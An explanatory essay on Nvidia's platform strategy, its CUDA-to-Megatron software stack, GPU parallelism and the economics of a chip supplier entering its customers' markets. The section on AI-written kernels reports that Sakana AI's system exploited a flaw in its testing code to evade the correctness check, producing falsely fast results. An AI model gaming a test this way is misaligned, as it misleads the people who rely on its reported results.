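# Nvidia's platform strategy and whether chip suppliers should compete with their customers

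## Nvidia's rule, its customers and the layers of AI computing

Nvidia is an American company that designs processors and the computer systems around them. It started as one of about 60 makers of 3D graphics chips, by the count of Jensen Huang, its long-serving chief executive. It now sells most of the accelerators on which artificial intelligence runs. Accelerators are processors specialised for highly parallel calculation, which makes up most of the work of training and running an AI model. Nvidia's are graphics processing units, or GPUs. In the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, Nvidia had revenue of $115.8 billion, about twice as much as a year earlier. Its gross margin was 74.8 percent, meaning that about 75 cents of every dollar of sales remained after the cost of making the product. Huang resigned in November, before Nvidia published those figures on 17 November, and returned as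 chief executive on 23 November, as NPR reported in *Trump claims credit as Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia* (2026).

Nvidia's customers use its chips to run businesses that Nvidia could enter itself. Some rent out computing power, some train AI models, and others write software for hospitals, banks or engineers. Nvidia has the money to do any of this and already does a little of most of it. Whether it should go further matters to its shareholders, the customers who depend on its chips, and competition authorities. Huang's rule of thumb is that Nvidia should do "as much as needed, as little as possible". Applying that rule requires knowing what work there is and which companies already do it.

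### The five layers

Huang describes AI as a five-layer cake. The layers are power, chips, infrastructure, models and applications, as listed in Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Accelerated Computing* (2026), which draws on an essay Huang had published the week before. The industry calls these layers the stack, meaning everything that has to be in place before a user gets an answer from an AI system.

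| Layer | What it supplies | Who operates there |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | Electricity for data centres | Power generators, utilities and grid operators |
| Chips | Accelerators, other processors, memory, networking | Nvidia and AMD as designers; Google and Amazon with accelerators of their own; TSMC as manufacturer; SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung for memory |
| Infrastructure | Data centres full of working computers, often for rent | Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle; smaller clouds such as CoreWeave, Nebius and Nscale |
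| Models | Trained AI models | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta; Nvidia, with its Nemotron models |
| Applications | Software that puts models to use | Microsoft, Synopsys, Cadence and thousands of start-ups; model developers with products such as Claude Code |

Nvidia's core business is in the chip layer, where it designs processors but does not make them. TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, makes the processors and packages them with other companies' memory, and contract manufacturers in Taiwan then assemble the racks. Nvidia now sells much more than processors. Huang told Stratechery that a data centre drawing one gigawatt costs perhaps $50 billion to $60 billion, of which land, power and the building take about $15 billion to $17 billion. Most of the rest goes on computing, networking and storage, all of which Nvidia supplies in some form. Huang argues that Nvidia should work on the design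 of the whole site because no customer will risk $50 billion without confidence that the data centre will work.

Accelerators earn nothing without electricity, and Huang regards energy as a harder constraint than chip-making capacity. He estimates that a shortage of chip-making capacity lasts two or three years, whereas new power supply takes longer.

Several companies operate at more than one layer. Google designs accelerators called TPUs, runs a cloud, trains the Gemini models and sells applications that use them. Economists call this vertical integration, meaning that one company operates at two or more successive stages of supply. Google also buys Nvidia's GPUs because many of its cloud customers want to rent them. If Nvidia opened a large cloud or a frontier model business, it would be integrating vertically as some of its largest customers already have.

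### Who buys from Nvidia

The largest buyers are the hyperscalers, the few very large cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave and Nebius, are newer and smaller cloud companies that mainly rent out AI accelerators. Model labs, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, need enormous amounts of computing to train large AI models, and they rent much of it from clouds. Other companies run machines for their own purposes, like the drug maker Lilly with its research supercomputer. Most application builders buy no hardware, but they influence which accelerators cloud companies buy, because clouds stock what their tenants ask for.

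Nvidia uses broader categories for these buyers in its accounts. On its *Q1 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), the company divided data-centre revenue into "Hyperscale", which covers the public clouds and the largest consumer internet companies, and "AI Clouds, Industrial and Enterprise", which covers everyone else. In the third quarter of fiscal 2027, Hyperscale accounted for $60.1 billion of the $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue and the other category for $47.5 billion, according to the summary of Nvidia's regulatory filing in secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Nvidia has published the same split for earlier quarters.

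| Quarter ending | Hyperscale ($bn) | All other data-centre customers ($bn) | Share of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | 10.9 | 11.6 | 52% |
| October 2025 | 35.1 | 16.1 | 31% |
| April 2026 | 43.1 | 32.2 | 43% |
| July 2026 | 48.7 | 40.3 | 45% |
| October 2026 | 60.1 | 47.5 | 44% |

The hyperscalers' share rose steeply until late 2025 and has since fallen back, because sales to everyone else nearly tripled in a year. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, put customers other than the hyperscalers at about half of the data-centre business. The exact figure at the time was 45 percent.

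These percentages are less reliable than they look because they depend on how Nvidia classifies its customers. In the quarter to July 2026, Nvidia moved one unnamed company into Hyperscale because the company's business model had changed, and restated earlier quarters to match. This reduced revenue from the other customers in the quarter to April 2026 from $37.4 billion, half of the total, to $32.2 billion. The reclassified company therefore accounted for about $5 billion in that quarter, and moving it turned an even split into a clear majority for the hyperscalers.

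The two categories also don't separate customers that build competing chips from those that don't. The venture investor Tomasz Tunguz (2026), in *Squeezing Neoclouds Pushes NVIDIA Back Toward Its Rivals*, treats the $47.5 billion as sales to neoclouds and leading model labs, which in his account build no competing chips, and the $60.1 billion as sales to companies replacing Nvidia's hardware with their own. That is a fair description of the hyperscale customers, but the other category also includes industrial companies and ordinary enterprises, and OpenAI is developing its own accelerator. A lab's demand can also be counted in the hyperscale category. According to Nvidia's results announcement, reprinted in TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion* (2026), Anthropic is getting more Nvidia capacity through cloud providers.

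Huang made a similar point in Nvidia's favour in *Jensen Huang*, an April 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Patel observed that five hyperscalers accounted for about 60 percent of Nvidia's revenue and had the engineers to do without much of its software. Huang replied that most of the Nvidia hardware in those clouds serves outside tenants, who chose Nvidia themselves. Patel was not persuaded, because many of the biggest tenants are model labs that can also make other accelerators work. Either way, a hyperscaler is both a buyer and a sales channel to thousands of smaller users, and it is also a competitor if it has its own accelerator.

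### Complements, installed base and foreclosure

A complement is a product that makes another product more valuable, as software does for a computer. All the other layers of the stack are complements to Nvidia's chips. If electricity gets cheaper, or a new model makes people want more AI, demand for accelerators goes up. Nvidia therefore gains from a plentiful supply of clouds, models and applications even when it earns nothing from them directly. If it moved up the stack, it would be competing with the companies whose work makes its chips worth buying.

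Huang puts Nvidia's installed base, meaning all its units already in use, at several hundred million GPUs, present in every major cloud. A developer who writes software for CUDA, Nvidia's platform for programming its GPUs, can expect the software to run on nearly all of them. That attracts developers, their software attracts buyers, and the buyers enlarge the base further. The effect is strongest for a start-up that does not yet know which cloud it will use, and weaker for a company like Google, which can write software for its own fleet of chips.

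The main worry when a supplier integrates vertically is foreclosure, which means weakening rivals by denying them an input or a route to customers, or by making either worse or more expensive. Suppose Nvidia ran a large cloud while GPUs were scarce, as Huang told Patel they are. Amazon and CoreWeave would then buy GPUs from Nvidia while competing with it for cloud customers, and Nvidia would have a motive to supply its own cloud first. Huang says Nvidia currently fills orders roughly in the sequence they arrive, adjusts for whose data centre is ready, and does not raise prices to what the highest bidder would pay. A supplier with no cloud of its own has less reason to depart from that practice, although it may still have reasons to favour one customer over another.

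### The rule and its test

Patel asked why Nvidia, with so much cash, does not become a hyperscaler. Huang said the company's philosophy is to do "as much as needed, as little as possible". Earlier in the conversation, he had described Nvidia's job as doing "as much as necessary and as little as possible" to turn electricity into the output of AI models. He explained "as little as possible" by saying, "whatever I don't need to do, I partner with somebody".

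The test behind the rule is counterfactual: would the work get done if Nvidia did not do it? Of the computing platform, Huang said that "if we don't do it, I genuinely believe it doesn't get done". The examples were these:

- NVLink, the connection that lets many GPUs exchange data fast enough to act as one machine. Huang thinks no one else would have taken the risk of building it as Nvidia did.
- CUDA, which Nvidia supported for 20 years while losing money on it for most of that time.
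- cuLitho, a software library for computational lithography, the heavy calculation that prepares circuit patterns for printing on silicon. Huang gives it as one of many libraries for particular fields that would otherwise not exist.

By contrast, Huang sees no need for Nvidia to build a cloud. "The world has lots of clouds", he said, and if Nvidia did not build one, "somebody would show up". Nvidia acted on this view in its deal with Groq, which designs chips for running AI models quickly. Huang told Stratechery that Nvidia hired the team and licensed the technology but did not want Groq's cloud service.

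CUDA is the best of these cases. Nvidia spent money on it for two decades, mostly without profit, which suggests that few other companies would have taken on the work. But that is evidence about the time when Nvidia began, and it may no longer hold. Large customers now write many of their own kernels, the small programs that each carry out one operation on an accelerator, and OpenAI has a programming system, Triton, whose output can run on chips from companies other than Nvidia. Several companies might now be willing to write software that only Nvidia would have written in 2010. Huang's rule, as he stated it, does not require Nvidia to hand over work when others become willing to do it.

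The rule's weakness is that Nvidia itself judges what is needed. Outsiders cannot observe what would have happened if Nvidia had held back, and the judgment depends heavily on how the work is described. Huang said that the world has plenty of clouds, then immediately said that the neoclouds owe their existence to Nvidia: "If we didn't help CoreWeave exist, they would not exist." When Patel asked how the two statements fit together, Huang answered that such companies must first want to exist, with a business plan and expertise of their own, and that Nvidia will invest if they need money to get started.

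This is consistent if "clouds" in general would exist anyway but a set of independent clouds built around Nvidia's GPUs would not. "As little as possible" then means helping to finance those clouds instead of running one. On that reading, though, the need is Nvidia's own need for more outlets, and almost any layer of the stack contains something that Nvidia's platform could use and no one else yet supplies. Huang's stated aim, to connect Nvidia's architecture with as many industries and countries as possible, sets no obvious limit.

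Nvidia's own position also affects whether anyone else will do the work. Huang says that "nobody knows our architecture better than we do" and that the engineers Nvidia assigns to AI labs often double the speed of a lab's software. That expertise is a good reason for Nvidia to do the job, but the same reason will apply to anything closely tied to Nvidia's hardware for as long as Nvidia knows more about that hardware than it tells others. An outside company may decline to write a library because the work is unprofitable or because it expects Nvidia to release a free one. Either way, Nvidia would find no one else doing it.

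Huang admits to one misjudgement in the other direction. When Anthropic was young and needed billions of dollars, he assumed that venture capital firms would fund it, as they do other start-ups. They would not invest on that scale. Google and Amazon did, and in return Anthropic used their computing, including accelerators they had designed themselves. Huang said Nvidia could not have afforded the investment at the time, but he also said he had failed to understand that the lab had no other option, and added, "I'm not going to make that same mistake again." Nvidia has since invested in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

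## The software Nvidia supplies, from CUDA to Megatron Core

CUDA, Huang's main example of work that no one else would have done, is the lowest of several layers of software that Nvidia writes for its GPUs. Libraries of ready-made kernels sit above it. The next layer includes Megatron Core, which trains large models across thousands of GPUs, and TensorRT-LLM and Dynamo, which run finished models for users. Nvidia gives most of this software away and makes its money on the hardware. Constellation Research reported in *Nvidia GTC 2026* (2026) that Huang said at the company's March 2026 conference that Nvidia was announcing 170 libraries, which he called its "crown jewels". People outside Nvidia have also written software at nearly every layer, which provides some evidence of what would have happened without the company.

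### From a PyTorch program to the chip

Most of the arithmetic in a language model is matrix multiplication, which combines two tables of numbers into a third. Researchers usually write their models in PyTorch, an open-source Python framework that began at Meta. A PyTorch program might contain the line `Y = X @ A`, where X holds the data and A holds some of the model's parameters. The line doesn't mention any chip. On a machine with an Nvidia GPU, this is what happens when it runs:

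1. PyTorch finds that X and A are in the GPU's memory and calls cuBLAS, Nvidia's library for linear algebra.
2. cuBLAS contains many different kernels for matrix multiplication. It selects one that suits the size of the matrices, the number format and the model of GPU.
3. CUDA places the kernel in the GPU's queue, along with the memory addresses of X and A. Nvidia's engineers also used CUDA's programming language and compiler to write such kernels in the first place.
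4. The GPU divides the output into small blocks, called tiles, and shares them out among its processing units. Each unit copies the matching tiles of X and A into fast memory on the chip, multiplies them, adds the result to a running total and finally writes the finished tile back to main memory.

Most of the engineering skill goes into the last step. *cuDNN* (Chetlur, Woolley and colleagues, 2014) describes how Nvidia's kernel fetches the next pair of tiles while multiplying the current pair, so that the arithmetic units don't have to wait for memory. This works because matrix multiplication uses each number many times. Multiplying two square matrices with n rows takes about 2n³ operations but involves only 3n² numbers. At two bytes per number, that is n/3 operations for every byte moved, which is about 1,365 if n is 4,096 but only 21 if n is 64. The arithmetic units therefore spend more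 of their time waiting for data when the matrices are small. Because the best tile size depends on both the matrices and the chip, engineers have to retune the kernels for each new generation of GPU.

The cuDNN library supplies operations specific to neural networks, such as convolution, which image models use heavily, and attention, which language models use to relate each word to the others. The NCCL library moves data between GPUs. One of its main operations is all-reduce, which adds the corresponding numbers on several GPUs and gives every GPU the total. In the common ring method, each of N devices sends and receives 2(N − 1)/N times the size of the data, according to *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026). Eight GPUs with one gigabyte each would therefore each send and receive 1.75 gigabytes.

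### What cuDNN replaced

Before cuDNN, the main neural network frameworks (Torch7, Theano and Caffe) each had their own kernels, which developers had to re-optimise as Nvidia's chips changed. Chetlur and colleagues, most of whom worked at Nvidia, proposed cuDNN as a shared library modelled on BLAS, a long-established set of linear algebra routines. Adding cuDNN to Caffe made a standard training job run 1.36 times as fast. At Baidu, the Chinese search company, a set of convolution layers ran 30 percent faster on average with cuDNN.

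The comparison with cuda-convnet2, a free library by the researcher Alex Krizhevsky, was closer. cuDNN ran at between 0.8 and 2.25 times its speed, so it was sometimes slower. But cuDNN's performance was more consistent across batch sizes. cuda-convnet2 did badly on batches of 64 images or fewer, while cuDNN still reached 86 percent of its maximum speed on batches of 16. When the researchers moved to the next generation of GPU, cuDNN used a larger share of the chip's capacity on every layer they tested, without retuning by the user.

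Huang says nobody else would have created Nvidia's specialised libraries, including its early work on AI. That is too strong for neural networks, because several groups were already writing the kernels when Nvidia began. But those groups had little reason to maintain a single set for everyone, on every new chip, for the next ten years, whereas Nvidia had a reason to do so and knew what the next chip would look like.

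### Why a large model needs many accelerators

A model that fits on one GPU when it answers questions may not fit during training, because training requires several extra numbers for each parameter. *ZeRO* (2019) set out the usual accounting for Adam, a widely used training method, and *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* itemises it:

| What the GPU stores for each parameter | Bytes |
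|---|---|
| The parameter, in a compact 16-bit format | 2 |
| Its gradient, which shows how to change the parameter to reduce the error | 2 |
| A more precise 32-bit copy of the parameter | 4 |
| Two running averages that Adam uses to set the size of each change | 8 |
| Total | 16 |

A model with 70 billion parameters therefore needs about 1.1 terabytes. Nvidia's H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory and the newer GB200 has 192 gigabytes per GPU, so this data alone would fill fourteen H100s or nearly six GB200s. The GPUs must also store activations, the intermediate results that training reuses when it works backwards through the model to compute the gradients. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), a technical report by Nvidia, puts the total for Meta's Llama-405B, which has 405 billion parameters, at about 12.9 terabytes, including 5.6 terabytes for activations.

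Time is the other reason to use many GPUs. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues, 2021) estimates that training GPT-3 on a single V100, an older Nvidia GPU, would take about 288 years.

### Splitting a matrix across two chips

Tensor parallelism divides individual matrices among several GPUs. In *Megatron-LM*, Shoeybi, Patwary and colleagues (2019) found a way to do this with little communication. Part of each layer in a language model multiplies the data by a matrix A, applies a nonlinear function to each number in the result, and then multiplies by a second matrix B. They split A by columns and B by rows.

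Suppose the data is X = [1, 2], the rows of A are [3, −2] and [1, 3], and the rows of B are [2, 1] and [1, 3]. For simplicity, let the nonlinear function replace negative numbers with zero. (Shoeybi and colleagues used a smoother function called GeLU.) On a single chip, X times A is [5, 4]. Both numbers are positive, so the function leaves them alone, and multiplying by B gives [14, 17]. With two chips, the calculation goes as follows:

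| Step | Chip 1 | Chip 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Part of A on the chip | First column: 3, 1 | Second column: −2, 3 |
| X times that column | 1×3 + 2×1 = 5 | 1×(−2) + 2×3 = 4 |
| After the nonlinear function | 5 | 4 |
| Part of B on the chip | First row: [2, 1] | Second row: [1, 3] |
| Result times that row | [10, 5] | [4, 12] |
| After an all-reduce | [14, 17] | [14, 17] |

Each chip stores half of each matrix and does half of the multiplication, and the chips communicate only once, at the end. If the chips had split A by rows instead, chip 1 would have computed [3, −2] and chip 2 [2, 6]. These add up to the correct [5, 4], but the chips would have to add them before applying the function. Applying it first would turn [3, −2] into [3, 0] and give the wrong result, [5, 6]. The chips would therefore have to communicate in the middle of the calculation as well.

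Shoeybi and colleagues implemented this with a few additions to ordinary PyTorch code. They trained a model with 8.3 billion parameters on 512 GPUs, splitting each copy of the model across eight of them. Together the GPUs ran at 76 percent of the speed that 512 separate GPUs would have reached without communicating. The single GPU used for comparison ran at 30 percent of its theoretical maximum speed.

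### Combining the kinds of parallelism

Tensor parallelism requires an all-reduce several times in every layer, which is practical only over very fast connections, and NVLink provides these within a server. To go beyond one server, Narayanan and colleagues added pipeline parallelism, which gives each group of GPUs, called a stage, a different set of layers. The stages pass small portions of data, called microbatches, forward through the layers and then back again to compute the gradients. The last stages therefore wait at the start and end of each batch, and the first stages wait in the middle. With p stages and m microbatches, the waiting adds a fraction (p − 1)/m to the ideal computing time. Eight stages and 32 microbatches add 7/32, or 22 percent. Giving each GPU two separate sets of layers halves the waiting but doubles the communication between stages.

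Data parallelism is the simplest way to split training across GPUs. Each group of GPUs has a complete copy of the model and works on different examples. An all-reduce then combines the gradients so that every copy gets the same update.

The total number of GPUs is the product of the three degrees of parallelism. For the 70-billion-parameter model, one could split each matrix over eight H100s and the layers over four stages. One copy would then occupy 32 GPUs, each holding 35 gigabytes of parameters, gradients and Adam's data, with the rest of its memory free for activations. Sixteen copies would occupy 512 GPUs. Narayanan and colleagues combined all three kinds of parallelism for a model with one trillion parameters on 3,072 GPUs and reached 52 percent of the hardware's theoretical maximum. In their experiments, a poor combination of tensor and pipeline parallelism could halve the speed.

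Microsoft researchers addressed the same problem with ZeRO, which keeps data parallelism but divides the stored data among the copies so that no GPU stores all of it. Narayanan and colleagues, whose team included people from Microsoft and Stanford, found their own method 70 percent faster than the version of ZeRO that divides the most data, on models of 175 and 530 billion parameters. Companies could therefore have trained large models on Nvidia's GPUs without Megatron, though probably more slowly.

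### Megatron Core today

Megatron-LM started as research code. Nvidia has since moved the reusable parts into Megatron Core, a library that other developers can use to build their own training systems. According to the project's main page, *Megatron-LM and Megatron Core*, the company moved all development into public view on GitHub in December 2025. Nvidia released Megatron Core 0.20.1 on 19 November 2026 (*megatron-core 0.20.1*, 2026). A companion library, Megatron Bridge, converts models between the Megatron and Hugging Face formats. Hugging Face is the main site for sharing open-weight models. Nvidia announced support for K-EXAONE-2, a 750-billion-parameter model from LG, on Megatron Bridge's *News* page the day the model was released in July.

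Megatron Core now has to handle mixture-of-experts models, which contain many small sub-networks (experts) and use only a few of them for each token, meaning a word or word fragment. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, has 685 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion per token. All the experts take up memory, but each does little work, so the GPUs spend more of their time exchanging data. For these models, the library adds expert parallelism, which places different experts on different GPUs and sends each token to the GPUs that hold the experts it needs.

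*Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* gives these speeds for training DeepSeek-V3:

| GPU | Number of GPUs | Trillion operations per second, per GPU | Tokens per second, per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1,024 | 368 | 1,412 |
| GB200 | 256 | 1,048 | 4,020 |
| GB300 | 256 | 1,233 | 4,730 |

Nvidia ran these tests with the text spread evenly over the experts, which real training only approximates. For conventional models, Nvidia reports reaching up to 47 percent of the theoretical maximum speed on H100s. When its engineers trained a GPT-3-sized model on 4,608 GPUs instead of 96, with the same batch size, the figure fell from 47 to 42 percent, so 48 times as many GPUs did the work about 43 times as fast.

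The tuning behind the DeepSeek-V3 results depended heavily on the hardware. On H100s, the experts were spread over eight servers, and the standard method of exchanging data between them would have taken nearly half the training time. On GB200s, NVLink connects 72 GPUs, so the same exchange stayed on fast links. The main problem then was that the CPUs could not launch kernels fast enough to keep the GPUs busy. Nvidia's engineers used different number formats and communication software on the newer machines, and half as many pipeline stages.

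For the H100s, that communication software was DeepEP, which DeepSeek had written and published. It replaced a standard method that used Nvidia's NCCL. DeepSeek had also trained the original model with its own framework instead of Megatron Core. Here a customer improved on Nvidia's software for Nvidia's hardware, and Nvidia then passed the improvement on to everyone else.

### Running finished models: TensorRT-LLM and Dynamo

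Once a lab has trained a model, it needs different software to answer users' requests, a task called inference. TensorRT-LLM speeds up inference on Nvidia GPUs. It uses special kernels for attention, stores numbers in formats as small as four bits, and adds new requests to a batch while earlier ones are still running. Nvidia made it fully open source in March 2025, according to the project's page, *TensorRT LLM*.

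Dynamo coordinates inference across many servers. A language model first reads the whole prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic, and then produces the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, which mostly depends on the speed of memory. Dynamo can give these two phases to different GPUs. It can also send a follow-up question to a machine that still has the intermediate results from earlier in the conversation, so that the GPUs don't recompute them. When Nvidia (2026) released version 1.0 in March, it said that Dynamo could increase the number of requests its Blackwell GPUs serve by up to seven times. That best case comes from a benchmark with one model, DeepSeek-R1, at one response speed. ByteDance, Pinterest, AstraZeneca and CoreWeave were among the companies already using Dynamo.

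The current version of Dynamo, 1.6.0, dates from 22 October 2026, according to Nvidia's *Releases*. Since August, Nvidia has also published an edition for companies that want enterprise support, which works the same as the free one. Dynamo doesn't require TensorRT-LLM. Nvidia lists version 1.6.0 as also working with vLLM and SGLang, two open-source inference programs that Nvidia contributes to but did not start.

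Dynamo also prepared Nvidia to add new hardware. Huang told Stratechery that when he announced it in 2025, he was already thinking about how to divide inference among different kinds of chips. Nvidia now does that with Groq's technology, which helps generate tokens. A company that only made chips would have found this harder, because it requires software that controls both kinds of hardware.

### What is open, and why Nvidia pays for it

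Nvidia's *LLM Info*, a guide to the company's open-source work, counts more than 1,000 open projects but excludes CUDA, cuDNN and TensorRT. TensorRT is the older inference product that gave TensorRT-LLM its name.

| Software | What it does | Source code |
|---|---|---|
| CUDA | Lets developers write kernels and run them on Nvidia GPUs | Mostly closed |
| cuBLAS | Linear algebra, including matrix multiplication | Closed |
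| cuDNN | Operations for neural networks | Mostly closed |
| NCCL | Communication between GPUs | Open |
| Megatron Core | Training across many GPUs | Open |
| TensorRT-LLM | Fast inference for language models | Open |
| Dynamo | Inference across many servers | Open |

Most of Nvidia's closed software is in the layers nearest the chip, where a rival could learn the most from it. The open programs are mostly in higher layers, where outside contributions are useful and wide adoption increases demand for GPUs. Open code can still depend on Nvidia's hardware, as TensorRT-LLM's kernels do, but other companies can adapt it. AMD, for example, has published a version of Megatron-LM for its own GPUs. CUDA's licence, by contrast, forbids users to decompile its output to run it on other companies' chips.

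Nvidia has a good economic reason to write this software. Suppose a set of better kernels costs $50 million and lets every new GPU do 1 percent more work. Nvidia's data-centre sales are $107.6 billion a quarter, so the improvement would be worth roughly $1 billion a quarter to its customers together. A customer with half a percent of those purchases would gain only about $5 million a quarter, and would probably not pay for the work, especially if it expected someone else to do so. Nvidia can justify the cost because better software helps it sell more GPUs or charge more for them.

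This explains why small customers don't write the software, but it doesn't show that only Nvidia could. Meta started PyTorch, OpenAI developed Triton, and researchers at Berkeley started vLLM. Companies also share the cost of such projects through foundations, several of which Nvidia supports. The argument also fits some of Huang's examples badly. Only a few companies need cuLitho, the library for computational lithography, and the largest, such as TSMC, could easily have paid for it but didn't know how to rewrite the calculation for a GPU. Huang made this point about accelerated computing in general when he told Stratechery that algorithms for ordinary processors "don't work well for GPUs" and that rewriting them can make a program 10, 50 or 100 times as fast.

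### How hard it is to leave

A customer that switches to another accelerator has to replace the parts of Nvidia's software that it uses directly. Someone who only writes PyTorch may have very little to replace. AMD's version of PyTorch accepts the device name "cuda", so many programs run on AMD's GPUs without changes. A company that has written its own kernels in CUDA, or has spent months tuning a large training system, has much more work to do. Some of that work is unavoidable even for customers that stay with Nvidia, since Megatron Core needed substantially different settings for Nvidia's H100 and GB200.

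CUDA's reliability is harder to replace. Huang told Patel that when a large system fails, developers need to know, "was it you or was it the computer?" So many people have used CUDA for so long that the fault is more likely to be in the developer's own code. Huang admitted that Nvidia still has plenty of bugs, but a newer platform can match CUDA's features long before it has been tested as much.

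Patel objected that these advantages matter least to the customers who spend the most. Hyperscalers and model labs write their own kernels to get the last 5 percent of performance. For a company that spends $10 billion a year on accelerators, that 5 percent is worth $500 million, enough to employ several hundred engineers. For a start-up that spends $10 million, it is worth $500,000, which might pay for one engineer. Nvidia's ready-made libraries are therefore most valuable to the start-up, but more than half of Nvidia's data-centre revenue comes from hyperscalers, which rent capacity to both start-ups and large labs.

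Huang replied that even the labs need Nvidia's engineers, who often make a lab's model run 50 percent faster, or two or three times as fast. He named no labs and gave no starting points, so these figures are hard to judge. Twofold or threefold gains can hardly come from faster matrix multiplication alone. Matrix multiplication takes less than half of the time in training DeepSeek-V3, according to *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core*, so even reducing that time to zero would not double the speed. Threefold gains would have to come from changes across the whole system, or from a lab whose code was slow to begin with.

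If Huang's figures are typical, they undermine part of Patel's argument, because labs that already got the most out of their GPUs wouldn't have anything close to a factor of two left to gain. But the figures compare two versions of a lab's software, both on Nvidia's hardware, so they don't show how much the lab would lose by moving to an accelerator whose maker also sends engineers to help.

### Portable alternatives

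Triton is the alternative Patel had in mind. (Nvidia has an unrelated product called Triton Inference Server.) In CUDA, a programmer writes instructions for individual threads, the smallest units of work on a GPU, and manages the chip's memory directly. In Triton, the programmer writes Python-like code for whole tiles of data, and a compiler works out the rest. The same kernel can run on Nvidia's or AMD's GPUs, though it often needs different tile sizes to run well on each. Many people use Triton without knowing it, because PyTorch's compiler produces Triton code for GPUs.

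Each chip still needs a back end, the part of the compiler that produces its machine code, and Huang pointed out that Nvidia has contributed heavily to the one for its GPUs. Nvidia's own TensorRT-LLM 1.2.0 also requires Triton, according to the release notes in NewReleases' *github NVIDIA/TensorRT-LLM v1.2.0*. Triton makes it easier to leave Nvidia, but it also makes Nvidia's GPUs easier to program, which Nvidia evidently values.

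JAX, a Python library from Google, passes whole sections of a program to a compiler called XLA, which can produce code for GPUs, ordinary processors and Google's TPUs. The programmer indicates how to divide the large matrices among the chips, and XLA adds the necessary communication, automating much of what Megatron Core's developers do by hand. JAX makes it fairly easy to move a model between TPUs and GPUs, but a lab with years of PyTorch code would first have to rewrite that code. On Nvidia's GPUs, XLA still uses cuBLAS and cuDNN for many operations.

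AMD's ROCm is the most direct substitute for CUDA. It has counterparts to cuBLAS, cuDNN and NCCL, most of them open source, and a programming language so similar to CUDA's that a tool can translate much of the code automatically. ROCm's weakness has been quality. When the research firm SemiAnalysis compared AMD's MI300X with Nvidia's GPUs in December 2024, it found AMD's hardware competitive on paper but the software so full of bugs that training required constant help from AMD's engineers. That test is two years old, and OpenAI has since agreed to buy AMD's GPUs on a large scale. A customer of that size can get AMD to fix its problems, but a small company has less influence, which gives it another reason to stay with CUDA.

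### Kernels written by AI

All these alternatives would become more attractive if AI could write good kernels for any chip. Patel argued that the task suits AI well because a computer can check each new kernel by running it, comparing the output with a known correct answer and measuring how long it takes. An AI system can repeat this thousands of times and keep the best version.

Google DeepMind reported in May 2025 that its AlphaEvolve system had found a better way to divide matrix multiplications into tiles for a kernel used in training Gemini. The change made the kernel 23 percent faster and cut Gemini's total training time by 1 percent. Because Google trains Gemini on TPUs, this improved a rival to Nvidia's hardware without Nvidia's help.

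The checking has to be sound, however. In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced a system that it said wrote CUDA kernels that ran 10 to 100 times as fast as the PyTorch versions. Within days, outside users found that some of the kernels were slow. Sakana acknowledged that its system had exploited a flaw in the testing code to avoid the check for correct answers. AI models have become much better at programming since then, but this also makes them better at finding flaws in a test, so the people who run these systems still need to know what a correct kernel looks like and how fast it can realistically be.

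Huang told Patel that Nvidia also uses "a ton of AI" to create its own kernels. If good kernels become easy for everyone to write, Nvidia's competitors will gain the most because they have the fewest now. But Nvidia would still know more than anyone else about its next chip before release, and developers would still have many more Nvidia GPUs than competing chips to run their code on.

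## When a supplier gains from entering its customers' markets

Clouds, models and applications make GPUs more valuable, just as Nvidia's free software does. Economists usually start from the view that a supplier in Nvidia's position can profit from all of them without owning any. That conclusion depends on several conditions, and Nvidia's markets meet only some of them.

### Two markups on one product

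Suppose one supplier makes the only usable accelerator, at a cost of 20 per chip. A cloud company needs one chip to produce one unit of computing and has no other costs. Demand for computing is P = 100 − Q, so users buy 40 units if the price is 60.

If the supplier runs the cloud itself, its profit is (100 − Q − 20) × Q. This is highest when Q is 40, so the supplier charges 60 and earns 40 × 40 = 1,600.

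Now suppose the supplier sells chips to an independent cloud company that is also a monopolist. If the supplier charges w per chip, the cloud company makes the most money by buying (100 − w)/2 chips. The supplier anticipates this and charges 60, the price that maximises its profit of (w − 20) × (100 − w)/2. The cloud company buys 20 chips and charges users 80. The supplier earns 800 and the cloud company earns 400.

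The two companies together earn 400 less than the integrated firm did, and users pay 80 instead of 60, because each company adds a markup without counting the sales the other loses as a result. Economists call this double marginalisation. *Modularity, Vertical Integration, and Open Access Policies* (Farrell and Weiser, 2002) traces the idea to Augustin Cournot, who described it in 1838. Double marginalisation is a good argument for entry, because a supplier that took over the cloud business would make more money and charge users less.

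But the supplier could also remove the second markup by selling chips at their cost of 20 and charging the cloud company a fixed fee of almost 1,600. The cloud company would then choose the price of 60 by itself. *Vertical Integration and Market Foreclosure* (Hart and Tirole, 1990) allows contracts of this kind, so double marginalisation plays no part in its theory of why companies integrate.

The supplier can also earn the full 1,600 without running a cloud if many identical cloud companies compete. Competition pushes the price of computing down to what these companies pay for chips, so when the supplier charges 60 per chip, users pay 60.

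### More customers and cheaper complements

Real markets lie between one customer and very many. If n identical cloud companies each choose how much to sell, taking the others' quantities as given, the supplier's best price is still 60 and its profit is 1,600 × n/(n + 1). That is 800 with one customer, 1,280 with four and 1,440 with nine. A supplier that depends on a few large clouds therefore gains when new ones open, which is one reason for Nvidia to support neoclouds. Nvidia's customers differ greatly in size, so the numbers indicate only the direction of the effect.

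The supplier also gains when other inputs get cheaper. Suppose each unit of computing needs electricity costing 10. If clouds compete, the supplier's most profitable chip price is 55, at which it sells 35 chips and makes a profit of 1,225. If electricity became free, it would charge 60, sell 40 chips and make 1,600. The supplier would gain 375 even though it has never entered the electricity business, so it would be willing to spend up to 375 to make electricity free.

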